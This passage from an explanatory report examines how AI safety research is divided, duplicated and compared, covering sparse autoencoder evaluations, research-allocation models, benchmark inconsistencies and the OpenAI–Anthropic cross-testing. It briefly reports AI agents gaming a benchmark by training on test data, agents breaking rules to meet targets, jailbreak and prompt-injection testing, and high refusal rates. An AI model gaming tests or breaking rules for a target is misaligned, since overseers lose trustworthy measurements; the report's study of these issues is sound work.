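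Marks disagreed with DeepMind's interpretation. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better probes, because a classifier that uses a few clear concepts doesn't necessarily work better in new situations. On this view, the experiment showed more about the limits of interpretability in general than about sparse autoencoders. A DeepMind researcher replied that people really want to detect harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoder had failed to find the right concept.

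Marks's objection seems right about this experiment, but he accepted that people who had expected the method to produce a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should now be much less optimistic.

A more basic problem emerged in 2026. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed either the feature directions or the activation patterns at random values. On three common measures, the random versions did almost as well:

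| Measure | Random baseline | Trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also reports a test on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features in advance. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

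None of the researchers behind this study, some of them at HSE University in Moscow, had worked on the 2023 papers or the 2025 tests discussed above, so it is a more independent check. The study also casts doubt on earlier studies that used these measures to argue that one design was better than another, because the measures barely distinguish a trained autoencoder from a partly random one.

It's hard to blame fragmentation for this problem, because a single large laboratory might have adopted the same measures and taken just as long to question them. The field seems to have lacked an early test by people who doubted the method, and more communication among its supporters wouldn't necessarily have produced one.

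Researchers are still developing sparse autoencoders. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) appeared in April, two months after Korznikov's study. Such work isn't necessarily wasteful. Smith and colleagues themselves recommended more work on the method's known flaws, and they praised one new design for reducing feature absorption, which distorts what the features represent. Another small improvement on measures that a random baseline can match would be harder to justify.

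### Evidence from a chip consortium

It isn't clear whether anyone has measured how much AI safety research is duplicated. Measuring it well would require finding out what each team knew when it started and what anyone learned from the second project, which is much harder than counting papers on the same subject.

Economists have tried to measure duplicated research in the semiconductor industry by studying a research consortium called SEMATECH. Fourteen American chip companies formed it in 1987, when they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the US government paid roughly half. More than half of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies.

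Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered two ways SEMATECH might have affected its members' research spending. Members might have spent more, because the consortium committed them to projects whose benefits would spread to other companies, or less, because they could share results instead of each doing the same work.

The possible savings from sharing were large. If all 14 members contributed 1% of their sales and the government matched the money, the consortium's budget would be 28% of one member's sales. If each dollar of consortium research could replace θ dollars of a member's own research, that member could cut its own research by 28θ% of sales and, after its 1% contribution, save (28θ − 1)% of sales. Membership would therefore save money if each dollar of shared research replaced more than about four cents of each member's own.

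Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales at member and non-member companies. Their data covered 71 companies from 1970 to 1993, including only six of the 14 members. They adjusted for each company's past spending, age and lasting differences from other companies, and for industry-wide changes in each year.

They estimated that membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. Using a rough middle value of 1.4 points, they calculated a saving of about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending. This reduction was relative to what members would otherwise have spent. Members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while non-members' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%.

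Irwin and Klenow thought this supported the sharing explanation. But some of the saving may have been public money replacing private money. The government contributed about $100 million a year, so total public and private spending would have fallen by closer to $200 million. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 current and former members about the effect on their budgets. Only five replied; three reported no change and two reported a reduction.

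The estimate has not held up well. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and code but couldn't reproduce many of the published results. Irwin and Klenow had apparently swapped the results for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets. After correcting this, Flamm and Wang found one of the main estimates was close to zero, although the version that gave more weight to large companies still showed a cut of about 1.5 points.

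The comparison group was also poor. Twelve of the 71 companies didn't make or design chips, while all six members were large manufacturers with a broad range of products. When Flamm and Wang compared the members only with similar manufacturers, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Adding 46 companies and five more years of data made the estimates even less stable. They ranged from an increase of 1.2 percentage points to a decrease of 6.5, depending on the companies included and the weighting.

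Even a reliable estimate of the cut in research spending wouldn't measure how much duplication SEMATECH removed. Flamm and Wang point out that companies which coordinate their research may also do less of it to maximise their joint profits, since research that gives one company an advantage takes customers from the others. Sharing can also increase spending, because splitting the cost of the early stages may make worthwhile some later projects that were too expensive before.

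Flamm and Wang cautiously conclude that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. They put more trust in the fact that members kept paying after the government subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before. This is good evidence that the remaining members found the consortium useful, but weaker evidence about the three that had left by 1993, which complained that SEMATECH had shifted from developing manufacturing processes to funding equipment suppliers.

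SEMATECH is most relevant to the parts of AI safety where everyone needs the same thing. Its members all wanted to make smaller circuits, so it made sense to test new equipment once and share the results. Training sparse autoencoders on a popular public model is a similar task, and a fifth team would learn little from doing it again. But a team with no stake in the method can be useful for evaluating how good those autoencoders are, even if it repeats an experiment that others have done.

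## How research effort is divided among problems

Research teams could avoid repeating each other's work and still crowd onto a few problems while neglecting others. Most AI safety researchers choose their own topics or work for someone who does, and nobody is responsible for checking whether these choices make sense together, which may leave a coverage gap.

### How people choose topics

Many researchers choose a job before they choose a problem. Someone who wants to work on the strongest models usually has to join a company, and then works on what the company needs. Companies can also discourage a topic without forbidding it, because few people want to spend months on work they can't publish. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that the company's review of papers by policy, communications and legal staff "definitely shapes what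 projects people are even willing to take on".

Researchers elsewhere need results that a conference will accept, which favours problems with a benchmark and a clear measure of success. They also need a model to study. Once somebody has released sparse autoencoders for a public model, writing another paper on that model's features takes much less work than starting on a problem for which no tools exist.

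Fashion also affects which problems researchers choose. Newcomers pick topics they have heard of and can find a supervisor for, and supervisors adapt to what newcomers want. In 2024 the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the boom in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

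Each of these choices can be sensible for the person who makes it, but together they can be bad for the field, depending on what people are rewarded for.

### Ten researchers and two approaches

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that researchers who want credit may divide themselves among rival approaches better than researchers who all pick the most promising one.

Suppose ten researchers each choose between approaches A and B. If n people work on an approach, its chance of success is

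A: 0.6(1 − 0.5^n)

B: 0.3(1 − 0.5^n)

The chance of success is at most 0.6 for approach A and 0.3 for approach B, and each additional person halves the gap between an approach's current chance and its maximum. The first person on A adds 0.30 to its chance of success, the second adds 0.15, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. If A and B have chances a and b of succeeding, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

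| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.70 |

If all ten choose the approach more likely to work, nobody works on B. But suppose the people on a successful approach share the credit equally. With everyone on A, each can expect 0.06 of the full credit, while the first to leave for B can expect 0.15. People keep moving until seven are on A, expecting 0.085 each, and three are on B, expecting 0.0875. Anyone who then switched from A to B would expect 0.070, and anyone who switched from B to A would expect 0.075, so they all stay.

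In this example, competition for credit has raised the chance of a solution from 0.60 to 0.70. A planner who moved one more person to B would add less than half a percentage point, so a lack of coordination barely lowers that chance.

That depends on the reward coming only from solving the problem. Suppose everyone on A also gets a benefit whether or not A works, such as a higher salary or an easy publication, worth a tenth of the full credit for a solution. With all ten researchers on A, each expects 0.16, which is more than the 0.15 a lone researcher on B would expect. So everybody chooses A, and the chance of a solution falls back to 0.60. The same happens if they all wrongly believe that B's ceiling is 0.1. If their opinions varied, somebody would probably try B.

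The example also assumes that researchers can switch approaches without losing productivity and that they have a complete list to choose from. An interpretability specialist might need years to become a good theorist, and the most valuable approach to AI safety might be one that nobody has thought of. In the formulas, the tenth person on an approach adds almost nothing, but some projects produce nothing until they have seven engineers, so they would fail if people were spread too thinly. The table also overstates B's value if the two approaches share a mistaken assumption.

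### Agreeing too early

The researchers in this example don't learn from each other, but Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, simulated scientists who do. They choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. They use whichever method they think is better, and revise their opinion after seeing their own results and those of their contacts.

Zollman found that groups of scientists were more likely to settle on the better method, but took longer, when each scientist heard from only a few others. In a fully connected group, a run of unlucky results could lead everyone to give up the new method at once, and then nobody produced the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

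In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed that more communication makes a group of scientists less reliable only in a small range of cases, where the problem is hard. The two methods have to be almost equally good, and the scientists have to be few or their experiments small. Otherwise, more communication made the group faster and no less reliable.

When teams pool their results, each is less likely to drop a better method by mistake, but all of them are more likely to drop it together. Suppose an old method works half the time and a new one works 55% of the time, and ten teams each test the new one 20 times. If they pool their 200 results, there is a 7% chance that fewer than half are successes and all ten teams drop the better method. If they keep their results separate, each team has a 25% chance of being misled. Two or three teams will probably drop the new method,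 but the chance that all ten do is about one in a million.

If the new method works 65% of the time, the teams should clearly share their results. Pooled results would mislead them only about five times in a million, while one in twenty teams working separately would still wrongly give up.

AI safety has problems of both kinds. When researchers compare two similar training methods on a small benchmark, an early result could easily discourage everyone from pursuing the better one. But the gap between sparse autoencoders and ordinary probes in Google DeepMind's tests was large, and it helped that several teams shared their disappointing results. Zollman's finding is also a poor argument for secrecy, because a field can share every result and still protect unpopular ideas by paying a few people to keep testing them.

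### What researchers published in 2025

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* is the broadest list of what people in the field work on, and covers the year to 30 November 2025. It groups work into research agendas, each a line of work whose papers share methods, aims or leading people. The reviewers collected papers, forum posts and a year of Twitter links, sorted them with some help from language models, and spent about two hours on each agenda.

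Adding up the outputs listed under each agenda gives a rough picture of where the published work is:

| Area | Agendas | Listed outputs | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and controlling models without studying their internals | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Multi-agent and social approaches | 6 | 62 | 8% |
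| Using AI to supervise, explain or align AI | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 3 | 13 | 2% |

Red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to see what goes wrong, is the largest single agenda, with 57 outputs. Sparse autoencoders and related methods come second with 44. The five agendas on using AI to supervise, explain or align AI, which include debate and other forms of scalable oversight, have 25 combined. Including a related agenda in the first row, on using current models to improve later ones, would add only 12.

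Counting outputs is a poor way to measure effort, so this apparent coverage gap may be misleading. The reviewers estimate that over 500 full-time equivalents work on "iterative alignment", in which companies adjust a model after looking at its outputs, yet they list only 18 outputs for it. Most of these people work on training teams whose results go into products instead of papers. A debate experiment with human judges may also take far longer than testing another sparse autoencoder variant, so the same effort would produce fewer papers on debate.

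The reviewers acknowledge in their *Methodology* that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems people can already write papers on. They are therefore most likely to miss the early, confused work that would show somebody had started to fill a gap. The list also contains some errors. A commenter pointed out that the entry for AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, gave invented titles for its three outputs. Given these omissions and errors, small differences between agendas probably mean nothing.

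The same reviewers guessed which basic problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. They used 13 problems from a 2023 list by the researcher known as davidad. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* gives these counts:

- 29 agendas address goals that fail to carry over to new situations.
- 26 address a superintelligence that could fool its human supervisors.
- 24 address the difficulty of specifying human values.
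- 6 address the difficulty of building a system that lets people correct it or shut it down.
- None address the possibility that any plan good enough to prevent catastrophe would be too complex for humans to understand.

The last problem's count of zero is less alarming than it looks, since one could reasonably count debate there too. The list also reflects one view of AI risk, and researchers who reject that view have no reason to work on some of the listed problems. Each agenda counts once, whether it has one researcher or a hundred.

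### What companies leave out

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared company and university research. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by people at five companies and six American universities. With a language model's help, they classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they split credit for it among those institutions.

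Safety makes up a larger share of companies' papers (16%) than of universities' (12%). But companies' safety work increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities do most of the research on bias. Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly few papers with authors from both companies and universities.

They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and effects. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The percentages in the table are shares of each group's papers on generative AI:

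| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

Strauss and colleagues list hallucinations among the neglected subjects, but the share of papers about accuracy is about twice as high at companies as at universities. Commercial incentives may explain the difference. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a fact, so a company gains by reducing such errors, whereas a study of how persuasive its chatbot is could become evidence in a lawsuit.

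Commercial motives can't be the whole explanation, because universities also publish little on most of these subjects. Strauss and colleagues partly blame a philosophy, originally from research on existential risk, that treats the model itself as the main source of danger. They also point out that the companies keep the records of how people use their products. If they are right, fragmentation may be causing a gap in coverage, because researchers who are freer to publish on these harms lack the data, and the companies that hold it have reasons not to publish.

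The figures probably exaggerate that gap. The listed search terms for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper on how well a chatbot diagnoses patients could easily go uncounted. Companies may also study these subjects without publishing.

Other groups can sometimes work on problems that companies neglect. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024. They singled out three neglected approaches: model organisms of misalignment (models deliberately trained to misbehave), the safety of interacting AI systems, and systems that are safe by design.

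The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 24 outputs on the theory and tools for aligning several AI systems. It also lists 17 on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely, and describes this as a new agenda that grew quickly. So other researchers may be working on problems that three companies publish little or nothing about, and the field can take up a neglected problem quickly when a striking result gives researchers something to follow up. Safety by design still gets very little work, with five outputs on systems that come with a formal guarantee.

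### Whether effort follows priorities

Identifying a coverage gap also requires knowing that the area matters. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work from 1 to 5 on whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gives a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

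Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with 21.25. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came second, tests for deception and scheming third, and monitoring of AI agents fourth.

Some of these priorities already attract a fair amount of work. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 31 outputs on tests for deception, scheming and situational awareness, 22 on AI control and 17 on monitoring a model's written reasoning. It lists only 6 on tests for weapons of mass destruction, but that area is the hardest to judge from public papers because researchers have good reasons to keep detailed results secret.

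The ranking is too weak a basis for setting budgets. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and they rated only the areas they knew. The top score rests on three ratings for importance and four for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had written important papers in each area, so respondents were often rating their own specialty. An area whose specialists rated generously could therefore rank above one whose specialists were harsher.

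The more useful finding may be that respondents thought eight areas were very important but didn't expect $10 million to advance them much. Some concern security, such as protecting model weights from theft, and others concern a deep understanding of models, such as extracting information that a model contains but doesn't output. A small grant or a doctoral project won't fill these gaps, so a lack of coordination could do the most harm in these areas.

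In May 2026 a meeting in Singapore produced another set of priorities, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They stressed preventing misuse and preparing society for it, developing safety methods for models whose weights anyone can download, and building tests and controls that still work when models undermine them.

The clearest mismatch is in work on downloadable models. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 5 outputs on making their safeguards hard to remove, against 44 on sparse autoencoders, though some of its 18 outputs on making models forget dangerous knowledge are also relevant. The review deliberately excludes misuse and social resilience, so it can't show whether people neglect them. The Singapore contributors thought existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so moving researchers to a different topic wouldn't have helped in those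 cases.

### Many organisations with similar ideas

Some critics think the field is too concentrated, with many separate organisations but too few ideas and too little review by outsiders. The Transformer article describes a community in which funders, nonprofits and company researchers live and work close together, mostly around San Francisco and London, which can let a few ideas dominate. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent methods their field already has.

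The article also cites a paper that compares research on AI scheming with research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behavior. The paper takes scheming seriously but raises the concern that a small, overlapping group writes most of the studies and already expects to find it.

People inside the field have made similar complaints. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, and several named insularity and a lack of independent thought among the field's mistakes. The experts were most excited about research on interpretability, black-box evaluations and governance. Interpretability and evaluations made up half of the outputs in the 2025 review, so effort seems to have followed the enthusiasm of people like these. That is reassuring if they were right, but the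 same pattern would appear if researchers were following a fashion.

Shared assumptions among research groups can be harder to notice than shared topics. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that the field assumes every sufficiently capable AI system will resemble an animal, with a single viewpoint and a drive to survive. Animals have these traits because of evolution, and he sees no reason to expect them in every AI system. If he is right, dozens of organisations could be working on different solutions to a problem they have all framed too narrowly.

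Several readers who replied on Transformer thought the criticism was out of date. One said most participants in the MATS training programme now publish at a major conference, and the UK AI Security Institute has worked hard to attract traditional academics. Another pointed to the diversity of organisations and approaches, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. McLean also found the experts more divided on important questions than an outsider might expect.

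The 74 agendas in the 2025 review support these replies up to a point, but the number of agendas shows little about how independent they are. All 14 interpretability agendas assume to some degree that people can usefully understand a network's internals, and the same person can work on several agendas. Sparse autoencoders had the most outputs of any interpretability agenda in 2025, yet Korznikov and colleagues' comparison with random baselines came only in 2026, which fits the critics' view. The reviewers also call technical critiques "somewhat rare", though they say they probably missed many.

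Research can be both fragmented and uniform, because teams that keep their plans and failures to themselves may still share a training programme, a donor and a set of assumptions. In the example with ten researchers, this happens when all ten wrongly believe that B is hopeless. Telling them about each other's work on A would save some effort, but none of them would try B. A common research plan could make things worse if its writers held the same belief, because it would remove the chance that somebody ignored the majority. Critics from other fields, and funding for people who disagree with the main agendas, would do more to get B tested.

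## Findings that cannot be compared or combined

Researchers may be unable to use each other's results even when they publish everything. This could delay progress even if no team wasted time, because no one could pool the evidence.

### From a definition to a failure rate

Suppose two teams test a company's claim that its new model won't help people cause harm. Team A checks only whether the model complies with harmful requests. Team B also penalises needless refusals, because a model that refused everything would do perfectly on Team A's test. Both teams could call their result a "safety score", even though they define failure differently.

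Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers reuse on many models, can use the same name for different measures. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks, several of which report a safety score. In one, the score measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, while in another it is a weighted measure of medical safety.

The teams may then choose different requests and settings. Team A might ask for harmful information plainly, while Team B disguises each request as a scene in a novel. They may also give the model different tools, background instructions or temperatures (the temperature setting controls how random its answers are).

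Even if the teams have agreed on everything so far, they can report different results because they score the answers differently. Suppose each team gives the model the same 100 requests ten times each, and 20 of the 1,000 answers are harmful. Team A reports the share of answers that were harmful, which is 2%. Team B reports the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer, which is 20% if the harmful answers came from 20 different requests.

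Both figures are correct. Team A's figure is more relevant to people who ask once, and Team B's is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. But a reader who sees only a 2% "failure rate" can't work out Team B's figure. If all the harmful answers had come from two requests that failed every time, Team B would also have reported 2%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in published research on jailbreaking. Studies often report an attack success rate, but some give each attack one attempt while others make many attempts and keep the best. In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, changing the temperature barely affected the average success of a single attempt, except at the highest settings. But it changed how the chances of success varied from prompt to prompt, so it could alter the best-of-many success rate while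 leaving the single-attempt rate almost the same. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the mistake to a drug trial that measures survival after three years in one group and after two in the other, a flaw that recruiting more patients wouldn't fix.

### Comparing models and making a decision

Now suppose Team B tests a rival model and reports a 10% failure rate. A customer who compares this with Team A's 2% will think the rival fails five times as often as the first model, when by Team B's rule it fails half as often.

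Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models through four benchmarks to see whether they would rank the models similarly. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. These are the failure rates for five of the models:

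| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. W was 0.10, below the average of about 0.25 expected from four random rankings, so there was no sign of agreement.

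The benchmarks don't necessarily contradict each other, though. A model can refuse harmful tasks and still obey instructions hidden in an email, so there is no reason to expect the same ranking on both benchmarks. InjecAgent also barely distinguished the models, because ten of the twelve had a failure rate of 0%.

The prompt injection results are harder to explain. Three leading models failed every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues think the AgentDojo result reflects a real vulnerability, because the rankings were similar across most of its simulated workplaces. But they calculated the failure rate by subtracting AgentDojo's "security" score from 1, which assumes that a higher score is better. If a lower score is better, the three models' true failure rate would be 0%, as on InjecAgent, and the rankings would still be similar across workplaces. Somebody should check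 this possibility before concluding that the two benchmarks disagree.

A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often people will make each kind of request. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a rough correction:

adjusted failure rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference in failure rates. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, these made up 0.05% and 5.9% of queries. The adjusted rates are therefore about 0.001% and 0.9%, a difference of roughly 800 times. (Yu and colleagues print 0.12% for sexual content, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

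The correction does not account for how bad each failure is, and one answer that encourages suicide may matter more than hundreds of explicit stories. Two companies that agree on every test result could still reasonably make different decisions if they have different customers or weigh the harms differently.

### What reviews of safety benchmarks have found

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, Solanke catalogued 195, and Li and colleagues found 40 that test the behaviour of AI agents. These lists presumably overlap a good deal, so adding the counts together would overstate the total.

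Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. 38% of the benchmarks ground their definitions in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. They coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative, but small errors wouldn't change the general picture.

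Solanke sees fragmentation, rather than a shortage of tests, as the main problem. Of the 195 benchmarks, only 7 count as popular, 165 are in English only, and 137 have code repositories that Solanke classes as stale. Some of these numbers are less worrying than they look, because a finished benchmark may need few updates and a field with many different risks needs many different tests. Solanke also gives examples of the same metric name being used for different measurements, but does not provide a full count.

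Agent benchmarks are plentiful, but their coverage is uneven. Of the 40 benchmarks, 9 deal mainly with risks from several agents interacting, and all 9 use simulated settings with limited tools. None of the 40 is mainly about robustness, which includes basic tests such as whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a request.

A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared results across dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore improve its safety score just by training a larger model, and present this as progress in safety research. The higher score may reflect a real drop in harmful mistakes, but it can't show whether safety research contributed. On some newer agent benchmarks, however, more capable models misbehave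 more often, so whether measured safety improves or worsens with capability depends on the test.

Companies don't report the same tests either. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but their reporting on benchmarks for responsible AI, including safety and fairness, is patchy. The trade publication AI News notes that in the report's table only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of these benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 has a result for StrongREJECT, a jailbreaking test. Companies with empty cells in the table may have run private tests, but outsiders can't compare those results.

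### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their private safety tests on each other's public models, and published the results in August. Each company switched off some external safeguards so that the other could test the model itself. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

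Anthropic found that o3 often behaved as well as its own best models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a hallucination test.

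The companies didn't attempt exact comparisons because of limits in their methods. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions replayed conversations that its testers had developed against particular models, so it could have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic had built its tool-use format for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic's scores also depended heavily on a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 starting prompts. Bowman and colleagues therefore consider the absolute values meaningless, but they trust the clear differences between models.

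Errors in automatic scoring also made the models harder to compare. On StrongREJECT, the Claude models seemed slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read many of the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. In one case, a landlord asked for help hiding discrimination against tenants. Claude Opus 4 suggested lawful criteria such as income and rental history, and the grader marked this as a failure.

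Anthropic's own methods also sometimes gave conflicting results. In long simulated conversations, o3 resisted misuse better than Claude Opus 4, but it did no better than the Claude 4 models when a different automated tester could choose its own approach and used many short conversations. Both results came from one company with shared staff and equipment, so merging organisations wouldn't eliminate this kind of conflict.

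The exercise still showed each company problems its own tests might have missed. It's unclear whether the companies have repeated it. Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much organisation. They thought publishing test materials would be easier to extend to other developers. OpenAI wanted more shared software and standardisation, and saw a role for government institutes.

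### What shared software can standardise

The UK AI Security Institute already offers free, shared testing software called Inspect. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of questions, a "solver" that puts them to the model and manages any tools, and a scorer that marks the answers. A team can run another team's test on a new model without rebuilding everything, and Inspect logs what happened.

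Using Inspect would help with problems like Anthropic's tool-use format, because it can use each company's normal method for calling tools. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as harm, which requests are realistic and whether the scorer is any good. Team A and Team B could both run their tests in Inspect, but one could average the ten attempts while the other takes the worst result.

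But if the teams shared their logs, a reader could calculate both 2% and 20% from either team's answers. Sharing logs may therefore make results easier to compare than agreeing on a single headline number would, at least when the answers don't include anything unsafe to publish, such as working instructions for a weapon.

### A comparison with COVID-19 drug trials

Medicine had a similar problem on a much larger scale in 2020, when researchers rushed to test treatments for COVID-19. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* covers trials registered by 3 April that year. The median planned size of a treatment arm in the randomised trials was 134 patients. If 20% of patients die without a drug, a trial needs 906 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting that the drug cuts deaths by a quarter. With 134 in each arm, the chance is about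 19%.

Seven such trials together would have had enough patients only if they had tested the same drug on similar people and measured the same outcome. Many were also badly designed. *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* reports that only 29.9% of early trials met its three criteria for being informative, which covered redundancy, design and feasibility.

*COVID-19 clinical trials* (Tikkinen, Malekzadeh and colleagues, 2020) names the RECOVERY trial as one of the exceptions. RECOVERY used a common protocol in hospitals across the UK and compared several treatments with usual care. By June 2020, a comparison involving over 6,000 patients had shown that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among people who needed oxygen or a ventilator.

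This is good evidence that a coordinated study can answer a question that many small ones can't. However, RECOVERY solved a shortage of patients per trial, and AI safety researchers can often collect thousands more model responses overnight. They struggle instead to know whether those responses represent the harm they care about. RECOVERY could count deaths within 28 days, but researchers have no equally clear outcome for whether a model is trustworthy. Companies also replace models within months, whereas a drug stays the same after a trial.

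The timing of common standards may be a better lesson for AI safety. *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* notes that researchers agreed on core sets of outcomes for COVID-19 trials, but published them after the first wave in the northern hemisphere, during which they would have been most useful.

### Training to the test

Shared tests also have a drawback, because companies will try to do well on them, and this can make the results misleading even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of a fix, none of which changes the true failure rate of 10%, and measures each on the same public test of 100 questions. By luck, the best version will typically fail only about 5 times. If the company picks that version and reports 5%, the fix will appear to have halved the failure rate when it had no effect. On a test with new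 questions, the measured rate would probably be around 10% again.

The questions may also end up in models' training data, since developers collect text from much of the internet and 89% of the benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review use fixed data. AI agents can cause the same problem. In one benchmark Solanke describes, agents had to improve other models, and some trained them on the test data or downloaded already-improved versions. Anthropic favors publishing test materials, which makes a test easier for others to repeat but also easier for a model to learn.

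This objection applies strongly to a single public test that everyone uses to decide which models are safe. It applies much less to common definitions, because two teams can agree on what counts as a failure and still write separate questions, keep some secret and replace them regularly.

Choosing a standard too early could do more lasting damage. If interpretability researchers had required the common measures for sparse autoencoders in 2024, they would have locked in measures on which partly random autoencoders score almost as well as trained ones. A standard safety test that mostly tracks general capability would reward companies for building more capable models. People who had invested in the standard would also have a reason to defend it.

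Standardising what researchers report carries less risk, because a team with an unusual test could comply without changing it. Li and colleagues suggest that anyone who develops an agent benchmark should report what threat it covers, how realistic the setting is, how uncertain the results are, how often the model refuses harmless requests, and how they checked any automatic judge.

They also want the field to adopt a common set of 8 to 10 benchmarks. Joint testing by governments or a planned industry standards body could encourage this. Shared benchmarks could make progress easier to track, but somebody would have to keep replacing them. InjecAgent, for example, dates from 2024, and even its harder setting could no longer separate ten of the twelve models that Li and colleagues tested.

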